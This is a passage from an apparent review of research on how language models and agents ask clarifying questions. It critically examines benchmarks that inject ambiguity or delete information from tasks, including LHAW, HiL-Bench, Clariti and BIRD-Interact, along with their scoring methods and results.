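Kim and colleagues took questions from three existing collections, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and FreebaseQA. They told GPT-4o to make each question ambiguous by making a noun phrase less specific or leaving out crucial details, and to change nothing else. They then used GPT-4o to check whether the new question had several valid answers. Because a model may pass too many of its own rewrites, human annotators checked the questions that passed, viewing each rewrite next to the original and answering yes or no. Each test set has 500 ambiguous and 500 clear questions.

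| GPT-4o's rewrite | Question it started from |
|---|---|
| Who wrote a 19th century novel? | Who wrote the 19th century novel 'Anna Karenina'? |
| What was the middle name of a former U.S. president? | What was President Gerald Ford's middle name? |
| Where in the UK was the actor born? | Where in England was actor Nigel Hawthorne born? |

The rewrites don't look much like questions that people ask. Someone who wants to know about *Anna Karenina* may misspell the title, but would be unlikely to ask who wrote "a 19th century novel". That question also isn't ambiguous by Lee and colleagues' definition, because it has only one reading, under which Tolstoy, Dickens and hundreds of others are all correct. The people checking the rewrites could not catch this, because they judged only whether a question had more than one valid answer. "Where in the UK was the actor born?" is unclear in a more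 ordinary way, since it refers to an unnamed actor.

Manual checking is still worthwhile. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) describes a similar process for questions inside conversations. Language models often produced "ambiguous" questions whose meaning was already clear from the conversation. For example, "What are their capabilities?" looks unclear on its own, but the previous turn was about bots, so "their" refers to the bots.

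The clear half of a rewritten set may also contain unclear questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues had a language model label TriviaQA, and it marked about 16 percent of the questions as underspecified. One example is how many levels there are in *Pac-Man*, where the answer could be 256 in total or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. If the same rate held for the 500 questions labeled clear in Kim and colleagues' TriviaQA set, about 80 would be unclear, and a model would lose marks for asking about them.

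The scoring is also lenient because Kim and colleagues counted any response as a clarification request if it contained a word or phrase from a list that included "ambiguous", "clarify", "not sure" and "doubt". A model could therefore get credit for saying it was not sure of the answer, or for asking a useless question. When asked where *The Old Man and the Sea* was published, one trained model said the question was ambiguous and asked which book the title referred to.

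### Are the rewritten questions easier?

The other two test sets come from SituatedQA, a collection of questions whose answers depend on place or time. The table shows the 2024 results for Llama 2 7B. The always-ask score is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of ambiguous questions. "All labels" is the same model trained on all of AmbigQA with its human labels, and APA is the version that writes its own requests.

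| Test set | Ambiguous questions | Always-ask F1 | All labels | APA | APA minus always-ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SituatedQA, place | 129 of 635 | 33.8 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 9.3 |
| SituatedQA, time | 876 of 3,671 | 38.5 | 36.9 | 41.9 | 3.4 |
| TriviaQA, rewritten | 500 of 1,000 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 9.1 |
| WebQuestions, rewritten | 500 of 1,000 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 76.6 | 10.0 |
| FreebaseQA, rewritten | 500 of 1,000 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 18.2 |

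APA's scores are 33 to 43 points higher on the rewritten sets than on SituatedQA. A model that always asked, without reading the questions, would also score 28 to 33 points higher on the rewritten sets, because half of their questions are ambiguous. APA's higher scores therefore don't show that injected ambiguity is much easier to spot. Compared with always asking, APA does about as well on the TriviaQA set as on SituatedQA's place questions. The model trained on all the labels does slightly worse than always asking on SituatedQA's time questions.

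Subtracting the always-ask score is a rough correction, because a balanced set leaves less room above it. A stricter check is to ask what the same behaviour would score on a different mix of questions. Suppose the model asked about all 500 ambiguous questions in the TriviaQA set. To get an F1 of 75.7, it must also have asked about 64 percent of the clear ones. On the mix in SituatedQA's place set, that behaviour would give:

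precision = 129 / (129 + 0.64 × 506) = 0.285

F1 = 2 × 0.285 × 1 / (0.285 + 1) = 0.443

This 44.3 is the lowest possible converted score. If the model asked about fewer of the ambiguous questions, it must have asked about far fewer of the clear ones to reach 75.7, and the converted score would be higher. The minimums for the WebQuestions and FreebaseQA sets are 46 and 59. The model's actual score on the place questions was 43.1. With the time set's mix of questions, the three minimums are 49, 51 and 64, and the actual score was 41.9.

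So part of the gap remains. It is clear for FreebaseQA but could be small for the other two datasets, at least compared with the place questions. For TriviaQA it is probably larger than the minimum. Kim and colleagues also report an F1 for correct answers to clear questions. A model that asked for clarification on about 64 percent of the clear questions, the rate used to calculate the minimum, could score at most 53. The trained model scored 59.3, so it must have asked for clarification on fewer of them.

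Some of the FreebaseQA rewrites seem easy to spot even without training. The original Llama 2 7B, when prompted to say so if a question was ambiguous, scored 76.6 on that set, ten points above always asking. With the same prompt, it scored below the always-ask level on WebQuestions and both SituatedQA sets.

Rewriting a question can also leave clues in the wording about whether it is ambiguous. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models and separated ambiguous from clear AmbigQA questions with 91 to 95 percent accuracy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that this compares original questions with disambiguated versions, which differ systematically on the surface. They instead compared questions that people had labelled ambiguous with ones labelled clear. Using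 the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the same three models, their classifiers scored the ambiguous question higher in only 71 to 73 percent of pairs, where chance is 50 percent. The two studies used different measures and read the model's state at different points, but the difference in results is large.

APA never trained on GPT-4o's rewrites, so it cannot have learned patterns specific to them. But a phrase like "the actor" with no name is easy to notice even without that training. The five sets also differ in subject and type of ambiguity, so these results cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from the rewriting. Measuring that would require natural and rewritten questions on the same topics, with the same share of ambiguous ones.

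### Rewarding questions for what they achieve

APA trains a model to produce a clarification request, but nobody answers the request, so the training cannot distinguish useful questions from useless ones. Most methods from 2025 and 2026 try to fix this. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method by Zhang, Knox and Choi in which simulated users answer a model's candidate questions, and the method favors questions that lead to correct final answers. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards both the timing and the content of questions. It uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes information from questions, lists what is missing, and rewards the model for asking about the listed items.

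Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward the timing and the usefulness of a question separately. Their method, CIGAsk, has a frozen copy of the model estimate the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

gain = log P(answer with reply) − log P(answer without reply)

For instance, if the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The model also gets a reward of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

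Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate about 1,300 example conversations never asked for clarification. After reinforcement learning, it asked for clarification on 87 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26 percent of the clear ones, and the F1 of its answers (their overlap with the correct wording) rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The model still asks too often. Only about 16 percent of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Without the reward for timing, it asked for clarification on only 17 percent of the ambiguous questions.

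In longer tasks, a request may lack several pieces of information, and a model has to choose which to ask for. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this choice in software work. They started with natural gaps in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports and feature requests, called issues, in real software projects. Experts had already noted what was unclear in some of these issues. From 112 badly underspecified issues, the researchers derived six kinds of missing information: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions.

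The researchers injected the gaps for their experiments by having GPT-5 rewrite 500 issues three times each, leaving out different kinds of information. They checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. On a sample of 700, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8 percent with the full issue to 23.7 percent with the shortened one. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success, using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over different combinations of the other factors. Error information contributed 0.183, implementation details 0.098, and expected behaviour 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

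Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the information people most often leave out is not the information that matters most, but their text and table disagree about what is most often left out. In the text, it is expected behaviour, missing from 65 percent of the underspecified issues, but the table gives that figure for error information. If the table is right, the information most often left out is also the most important. The discrepancy does not affect the training method, because the estimates of importance do not depend on these frequencies.

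The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Clariti, to write questions for the coding agent. It first imitated 3,000 examples and then learned by reinforcement from 1,000 issues, all from projects outside the test. A language model judged each set of questions in four steps:

- Does the shortened issue already answer them?
- Are they generic, or repeats of one another?
- Could the user answer them, judging by the full issue?
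- Do they ask for the kinds of information that matter most?

The reward is the average of the four scores. A set that fails one step scores zero on the later steps, which stops the model from earning credit for easy questions whose answers are already available to it.

The final test used 250 shortened issues. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full text.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per issue |
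|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – |
| Clariti after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | – |

Clariti led GPT-5, a model that has since been superseded, by only three issues out of 250, so the two are effectively level. But Clariti asked 41 percent fewer questions, and it recovered three quarters of the performance the agent lost when information was missing. It also asked for different things, with 26 percent of its questions about error information, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's. In one case the shortened issue described unwanted spaces in a PDF. Clariti asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked for, among other things, the intermediate typesetting file and whether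 the spaces in it were explicit, which someone reporting a bug may well not know.

The last two parts of the reward both seem to matter. Success fell to 32.0 percent without the score for relevance and to 24.4 percent without the score for answerability, which is barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the second drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37 to 34 percent. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34 percent, yet the agent solved 29.6 percent of tasks when GPT-5 nano asked the questions.

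Every issue in the final test had information missing, so the test does not show whether Clariti would avoid asking questions when an issue is complete. The simulated user can answer only from the original issue, including the parts that GPT-5 removed. A question about anything else counts as unanswerable, even if the person who reported the bug could have answered it.

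## Removing information from long agent tasks

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested clarifying questions on software repairs, which take an agent many steps. A wrong assumption in such a task can spoil a lot of later work, so a missing detail may do more harm than it would in a trivia question. But an agent can also open files, run searches and query databases, and may find a deleted detail without asking. A benchmark builder who removes a sentence from the instructions therefore can't tell from the text alone whether the agent can still get that information.

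### Testing whether a deletion matters

In February 2026, the data company Scale AI released *LHAW*, which tests this by running agents on every shortened task. Its researchers took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (work with online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated software firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). They kept only tasks that leading models could at least half finish with complete instructions, so that later failures would mostly come from the missing information.

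The method has three phases. First, a language model divides the instructions into segments that someone could remove. It labels each segment as part of the goal, a constraint, an input (such as a file location) or context, and gives it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates whether the task would fail without the segment, and guessability whether an agent could infer it. Together they give a ranking:

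priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A vital file name that no agent could guess has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If an agent might work it out, the priority falls to 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

In the second phase, the model writes shortened versions of the task. It can delete a segment, or replace it with a vague phrase such as "the file" or a generic one such as "appropriate format". The released tasks use only deletions of one or two segments. Vague phrases can be harder for agents than deletions, because agents tend to confidently assume a meaning for "the file" but may notice when the instructions mention no file.

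In the third phase, agents attempt each version several times, and the outcomes determine its class.

| Class | Outcome of the runs | Versions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, but the runs end differently | 94 |
| Benign | Every run reaches the same successful result | 70 |
| New task | Every run fails the original checks but completes the changed request | None (discarded) |

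The fourth class deals with a weakness of deletion, which is that the shortened request can still be clear. Without its age range, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". An agent that stopped to ask about ages would be over-asking. An agent that lists everyone has done what the user asked, but its list would fail the original task's checks. Scale AI's summary of *LHAW* describes the result as a valid but different task. A language model judges whether the agent's runs completed the changed request, and the researchers discard the version if the runs did. This removed 18 of the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, or 8 percent. The three benchmarks together supplied the final 285 versions.

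The same weakness affects AM-Bench, whose tasks also come in versions with information missing. In one scheduling task, the version with missing constraints drops a ban on opening restricted material, but Huang and colleagues still check the agent's actions against the ban. A careful agent might avoid obvious secrets anyway, but it has no more reason to ask about an arbitrary hidden rule than about a missing age range. The zero success rate for missing constraints is therefore stronger evidence that leaving out a rule harms the user's results than that agents overlook unclear requests.

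The next table gives *LHAW*'s results on MCP-Atlas as pass@3, the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of three attempts. In the columns marked "can ask", the agent could question a simulated user that had access to the deleted text.

| Model | Complete instructions | One deletion | One deletion, can ask | Two deletions | Two deletions, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
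| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Being able to ask raised scores by 11 to 32 points after one deletion and by 27 to 42 points after two. *LHAW* attributes the difference to the user having more information to provide. Four of the five models ended up with higher scores after two deletions than after one, but the two groups contain different tasks (38 and 62, judging by the percentages), so this doesn't mean that a second deletion helps.

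The drop in scores from complete to shortened instructions comes partly from the design. The researchers chose the mix of classes, and half of the MCP-Atlas versions are outcome-critical, so the design largely ensures low scores without questions. Three models have perfect scores on the complete instructions because the researchers kept only tasks that all three had solved. These models would probably fail a few of the complete tasks on a second try, so some of the loss that remains after asking may be chance. The gain from asking is more informative because the selection did not determine it in advance.

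That gain varied widely. On TheAgentCompany it was 4 to 7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs and gained 22 points, reaching 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of runs and gained nothing, but it had the highest score when models could not ask, at 79 percent.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

*LHAW* removes information only from the instructions. In real projects, a gap may become apparent halfway through, such as when a school database has seven similar rating columns and the request doesn't say which one to use. Trinh and colleagues, also at Scale AI, built HiL-Bench around gaps of this kind. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark in which a model turns a plain-language question into a database query. Human specialists wrote 1,131 gaps into these tasks, an average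 of 3.8 per task. Of these gaps, 42 percent involve missing information, 36 percent involve ambiguity, and 22 percent involve contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

Each gap had to meet seven criteria:

- It could plausibly arise in real work.
- It prevents a correct result.
- It has one exact answer.
- An agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying every option.
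- Settling it doesn't reveal the answer to another gap.
- Nothing else the agent can read contains the answer.
- It grows out of the existing task and doesn't add a demand that no engineer would think of.

Reviewers went through every task five or six times. The researchers also ran models on the tasks and kept a task only if the models solved it at most 5 percent of the time without asking questions and at least one model usually solved it once it had all the answers.

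Some of these criteria are in tension with the first one. The fourth rules out common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer could guess them. Real requests leave out many such details, and a good assistant fills them in without asking. HiL-Bench is therefore a good test of whether an agent asks when it has to, but a weaker test of whether it can fill small gaps without asking. Every task also has gaps, so the benchmark can detect unnecessary questions only in tasks where some questions are necessary.

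To check that the gaps surface during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without the databases or their documentation, but still let it ask questions. The share of gaps it asked about (recall) fell from 61 to 11 percent. Recall fell least for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. The test covers one model and half of the benchmark, but the large drop suggests that benchmarks like CLAMBER, which give a model little more than the request, leave out most gaps of this kind.

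Agents ask their questions through a tool. A second language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns either the prepared answer or "irrelevant question". Ask-F1 is an F1 score in which precision is the share of questions that address a gap. The agent from the earlier example, which found four of five gaps with 50 questions, scores 14.5 percent. It would have scored 53 percent if it had found the same four gaps with ten questions.

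| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
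| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The share of tasks solved (again pass@3) falls so far partly because an agent has to find every gap in a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in 0.61⁴ = 14 percent of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on 36 percent of tasks. It actually solved 39.3 percent. When tasks have several gaps, task success therefore understates how often the model notices them, and recall is a better measure.

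Precision has less effect on whether a task succeeds. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks. It asked 4.7 questions per task, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5, a newer model, solved 32 percent of the software tasks, with a recall of 55 percent, and 27 percent of the database tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 1.3 percent of the software tasks.

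In some failures, the model made an assumption without saying so. In one database task, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database. GPT-5.4 used the column anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".

DiscoBench, the benchmark in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, puts several gaps into a chain of web searches. Its builders chose steps where the right answer resembles other candidates, and replaced the detail that identified it with one that several candidates share, such as a common author. The 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 of these gaps, though 27 percent are factual errors in the question, which an agent can often spot by searching.

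Agents that searched and then asked the simulated user got past 93.4 percent of the unclear steps. Agents that guessed with little searching got past 56.5 percent, and those that searched repeatedly and then guessed got past 51.9 percent. The figure for asking is high partly because the user's reply is a clue written to settle that exact point. The agents also chose their own approach, so harder steps may have led to more searching. Even so, repeated searching probably turned up several candidates, and the agents picked one without telling the user about the others.

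### When an answer still helps

If gaps in the instructions become apparent during the work, the value of an answer may depend on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the *LHAW* versions. They prevented the agents from asking questions and instead inserted the deleted information as a user message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the steps that the agent usually took with complete instructions. The table shows pass@3 on MCP-Atlas.

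| Deleted information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

A goal affects nearly everything an agent does, so an agent that learns it late has already done most of its work wrong. A missing input, such as the location of a file, affects only some steps, and agents can sometimes find it themselves. The results fit this explanation, but the samples are small. The goal figures come from 18 pairings of a task version with a model, so the fall from 78 to 50 percent is a fall from 14 successes to 9.

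Gulati and colleagues also state in their summary that clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no clarification, which is a more general claim than their detailed results support. On MCP-Atlas, late information about the goal made almost no difference, and the only clarification clearly worse than none was information about inputs given 90 percent of the way through the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90 percent solved 71 percent of tasks, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it.

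In another 300 sessions, the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, with its first question coming 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. But the steep early drop that defines the "best time" comes from MCP-Atlas, while these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where the timing of information about the goal had no reliable effect.

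HiL-Bench adds a reason not to ask everything at the start, since an agent can't ask which of seven rating columns to use until it has opened the database. But an agent can usually tell from the instructions that a goal is missing. Asking about goals first and about data after inspecting it would fit both sets of results.

### What makes an agent ask

A model runs inside a harness, the software that assembles its instructions, runs its tools and records what it has done. Huang and colleagues tested how much the harness matters by running each of five models in each of four harnesses on AM-Bench, 20,160 runs in total. On the unclear versions, agents asked for clarification in 26.6 percent of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. Asking rates varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) than between models (3.9 points), but this result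 depends on NullClaw, since the other three harnesses differed by only about two points.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the benefit of asking is again an estimate based on their results with complete instructions. On this estimate, NullClaw moves from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead. It assumes that any question, however poor, would recover all the missing information, so it favours harnesses that ask often.

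Prompts also change how often agents ask questions. In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, *LHAW* added a note about the user to the instructions. The model asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the note described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The gain in partial progress on the tasks fell proportionally less, from 25.6 to 16.7 points. On DiscoBench, a reminder to watch for ambiguity raised the average F1 for detecting it across ten models from 45.3 to 64.9 percent, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6 to 33.7 percent.

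Training can make agents ask as well. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, an open model. Each question that hit a gap earned 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated one cost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one therefore earns 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end. If a question has a probability p of finding a gap, it is worth asking when

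0.55p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 0.15. The reward thus tolerates around five wasted questions for each useful one. Even so, precision improved along with recall and task success.

The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Each version also improved on the kind it had not seen, which suggests that it learned more than habits specific to one field. However, the gaps in both kinds of task meet the same seven criteria, and the same tool answers the questions, so the result doesn't show that the skill would carry over to gaps that arise naturally.

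### Starting from real requests

Two benchmarks of search and research tasks base their injected gaps more closely on what people leave out. For one of them, Wen and colleagues first collected real examples from three junior researchers, who used a research agent for their own work over two weeks and rewrote their questions until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained information that the first lacked. The additions concerned scope, such as a period or population, in 45 percent of these pairs, technical terms in 37 percent, and preferences about the answer in 33 percent, with some pairs having more than one type. The participants shared only questions that had failed at the first attempt, so these figures do not describe requests in general.

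A language model then removed the same three types of information from questions in existing research benchmarks. To test whether such rewrites look natural, Wen and colleagues applied the method to the participants' final questions and paired each result with the same participant's original question. They asked GPT-4o which of the two a person had written. It was right 58 percent of the time in one round and 54 percent in another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o is an old model that wasn't trained for this task, and a classifier trained on labelled examples might do better.

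Removing all three types of information lowered the quality of the agents' answers by 60 to 65 percent on one benchmark and by 26 to 53 percent on the other two. Their citations still supported their claims about as well as before. The agents were answering a different question, often competently. In one example, the complete question was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the rewrite left out the operation, the answer was mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

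As with the missing age range, the shorter question is valid and the agent answered it. Wen and colleagues score every answer against the complete question and don't filter out new tasks. They have more justification than most, since the participants' first questions had failed in the same way. But an agent that saw only the shorter question would have little reason to suspect that the user had an operation in mind.

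In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined and tidied queries that people had entered into the Chinese search engine Baidu to produce 518 clear requests. They then made each one ambiguous by removing details such as the time, place or criteria. The requests therefore reflect real users' needs, but the researchers introduced the gaps.

The tested model receives the blurred request and asks one, two or three questions. A simulated user who has the clear request answers only with what that request explicitly states, and otherwise replies "unknown". Another model rewrites the blurred request using these answers alone, and a fixed search agent, WebDancer, carries out the rewritten request. A reference answer to the clear request contains a set of important facts, and the score is the share of them that the agent recovers.

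Without questions, the average score was 19.4 out of 100. One question raised it to between 22.5 and 26.5, depending on which model asked, and three raised it to between 26.2 and 28.3. The gain also depends on which model judges the answers. With the original judge, one question by GPT-5.2 added 7.0 points. With a GPT or Claude model as judge, it added only 2.1 or 2.4 points, although GPT-5.2 stayed ahead of the other model compared.

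When models could ask only one question, the simulated user replied "unknown" 60 to 70 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues consider this lack of information the main obstacle to better scores. However, when GPT-5.2 asked three questions instead of one, the share of conversations with no usable answer fell from 62 to 19 percent, yet its average score stayed at about 26. Apparently, the additional answers were not the ones needed for the search, or the search agent failed to use them.

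### Questions without a registered answer

Three common objections to injected ambiguity are that the gaps don't matter, that they are all visible at the start, and that each request has only one. The first mostly doesn't apply to *LHAW*, which uses the outcomes of actual runs to determine which deletions matter. HiL-Bench and DiscoBench largely answer the other two. But in all three benchmarks, the builders know in advance what is missing, and the simulated users can supply only that information.

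In *Clarify-Then-Search*, between 75 and 87 percent of questions about location alone got the reply "unknown". Huang and colleagues treat such questions as a waste, and some are, because location doesn't matter to every request. But a real person who asks about school admissions or rental prices knows which city they mean, even if they didn't type it. The simulated user has only the original clear request, so it can't name the city if that request leaves it out. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a pointless question from a useful one about something missing from the original request.

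In *HiL-Bench*, an agent that asks about a real uncertainty the specialists didn't list receives "irrelevant question" and loses precision. A question that covers two listed gaps gets credit for only one. The simulated user in *LHAW* is milder and tells the agent to use its own judgement about anything except the deleted segments. These restrictions make scores repeatable, and a freer simulated user might invent requirements. But a high score then shows skill at finding the gaps that the benchmark's builders chose, which may differ from those a particular user would care about.

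Some gaps have no answer yet because the user hasn't decided. Someone who asks about low-budget horror films may have no budget cut-off in mind until they see the range of budgets. A helpful assistant might show them that range, suggest a cut-off, or report whether a different one changes the result. HiL-Bench excludes these cases by requiring one exact answer for every gap.

The researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues may have been in a similar position when they added details to their questions after reading an unsatisfactory answer. In some cases they had probably known the details all along but hadn't typed them. In others, they may not have known what they wanted until they read the answer, in which case they couldn't have answered a clarifying question at the start. A benchmark that deletes a detail from a finished question simulates only the first case, in which the user already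 knows the detail.

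## Making database and data-science requests ambiguous

A question about a database may look ambiguous until someone opens the tables. "List users by status" has one meaning if there is only one status column, but more than one if there are separate columns for account status and login status. People who build database tests therefore have to make sure that a request is still ambiguous when the model can see the data. Dutta and colleagues objected to injected ambiguity in this field, where tests use some of the most elaborate injection methods.

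### AMBROSIA: databases built around an ambiguity

In 2024, Saparina and Lapata, in *A Benchmark for Parsing Ambiguous Questions into Database Queries*, approached the problem from the other end and generated databases to suit the ambiguities. Earlier builders had copied and renamed tables in existing databases, which Saparina and Lapata considered unrealistic. Their benchmark, AMBROSIA, has 846 small databases written by a language model and 1,277 ambiguous questions written by people. The questions are of three kinds:

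- **Scope.** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for each gym, or for the classes that all gyms have in common.
- **Attachment.** In a request for "the writers and editors on a work-for-hire", the contract type may apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- **Vagueness.** "Who issued CD Special?", about a bank product, may ask for the bank, the branch or both.

The models could not ask clarifying questions and had to write a database query in SQL for each reading. The best model, Llama 3 70B, produced 31 percent of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and 65 percent for clear versions of the same questions. Most of this gap arises because models usually wrote a query for only one reading. The ambiguous questions have 2.3 readings on average, so a model that wrote one query each time and got it right 65 percent of the time would score about 28 percent.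 For scope questions, more than 80 percent of Llama's correct queries gave the separate lists, which is the reading many people would probably choose too.

### BIRD-Interact: an SQL fragment for every ambiguity

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIRD-INTERACT*, had 12 trained annotators add ambiguity to clear database questions that already had a correct SQL query. The annotators paired each ambiguity with the fragment of the query that resolves it. For example, they paired "Find elderly people" with the condition "age > 80". The edited task had to be impossible to solve without clarification, but an expert who received all the clarifications had to be able to reconstruct the exact query.

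Some of the ambiguities are vague words, such as "recent". Others concern technical details, such as how many decimals to use or how to rank ties. The annotators also deleted definitions from each database's documentation. In one task, a museum employee wants to know which artefacts need "urgent care". If the model asks what that means, the user names a vulnerability score. The documentation no longer defines that score, so the model has to ask the user another question.

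The main set has 600 tasks with an average of 3.9 ambiguities each. A second set has 300 tasks with simpler databases and an average of 5.2 ambiguities each. Every task includes a follow-up request, which the model receives only if it solves the first one.

Models work in one of two modes. In the conversational mode, a model may ask as many questions as the task has ambiguities, plus three. It then submits a query and gets one chance to correct it. In the agent mode, every action has a price: 2 units for a question, 3 for submitting a query, and 0.5 or 1 for looking something up or running a trial query. With m ambiguities, the budget is

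B = 6 + 2m + 2 × 3

A task with four ambiguities thus has a budget of 20 units. Four questions and one submission use 11, leaving 9 for exploring the database or trying again.

| Model | Conversation: first request | Conversation: both requests | Agent: first request | Agent: both requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 8.7% | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 12.7% |
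| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| o3-mini | 24.0% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 8.5% |

These four did best among the seven models tested in at least one mode, and newer models have since replaced all of them. GPT-5 came last in conversation but first as an agent. Its conversational results improved when Huo and colleagues gave it the clarifications that Qwen-3-Coder or o3-mini had obtained, so poor questions explain part of its low score.

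Huo and colleagues also conclude that follow-up requests are harder than first requests, but their percentages count a follow-up as failed if the model never reached it. The models solved between 28 and 66 percent of the follow-ups they did reach, a higher rate than for first requests in every case. The tasks in which they reached the follow-up were probably easier to begin with, and the annotators had put the ambiguities in the first request.

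A language model plays the user. It classifies each question as about a listed ambiguity, about another detail of the correct query, or improper, such as a request for the answer itself. It refuses improper questions and answers the rest using the correct query and the relevant fragment. It therefore answers a wider range of questions than the simulated user in HiL-Bench's database tasks, which doesn't answer questions about unlisted gaps. When human experts played the user in 100 tasks, the seven models' success rates correlated at 0.84 with their success rates under the simulated user. The correlation was 0.61 for a simulated user without the classification step. Both correlations are imprecise because they cover only seven models.

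### Correct answers that rest on guesses

A model can pass a BIRD-Interact task without resolving every ambiguity in it. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Claude Opus 4.8 as both the agent and the simulated user. To separate the ability to ask clarifying questions from SQL skill, they kept only tasks that the model solved when it received the clarifications in advance. That left 171 of the 300 tasks in the smaller set and 225 of the 600 in the main one.

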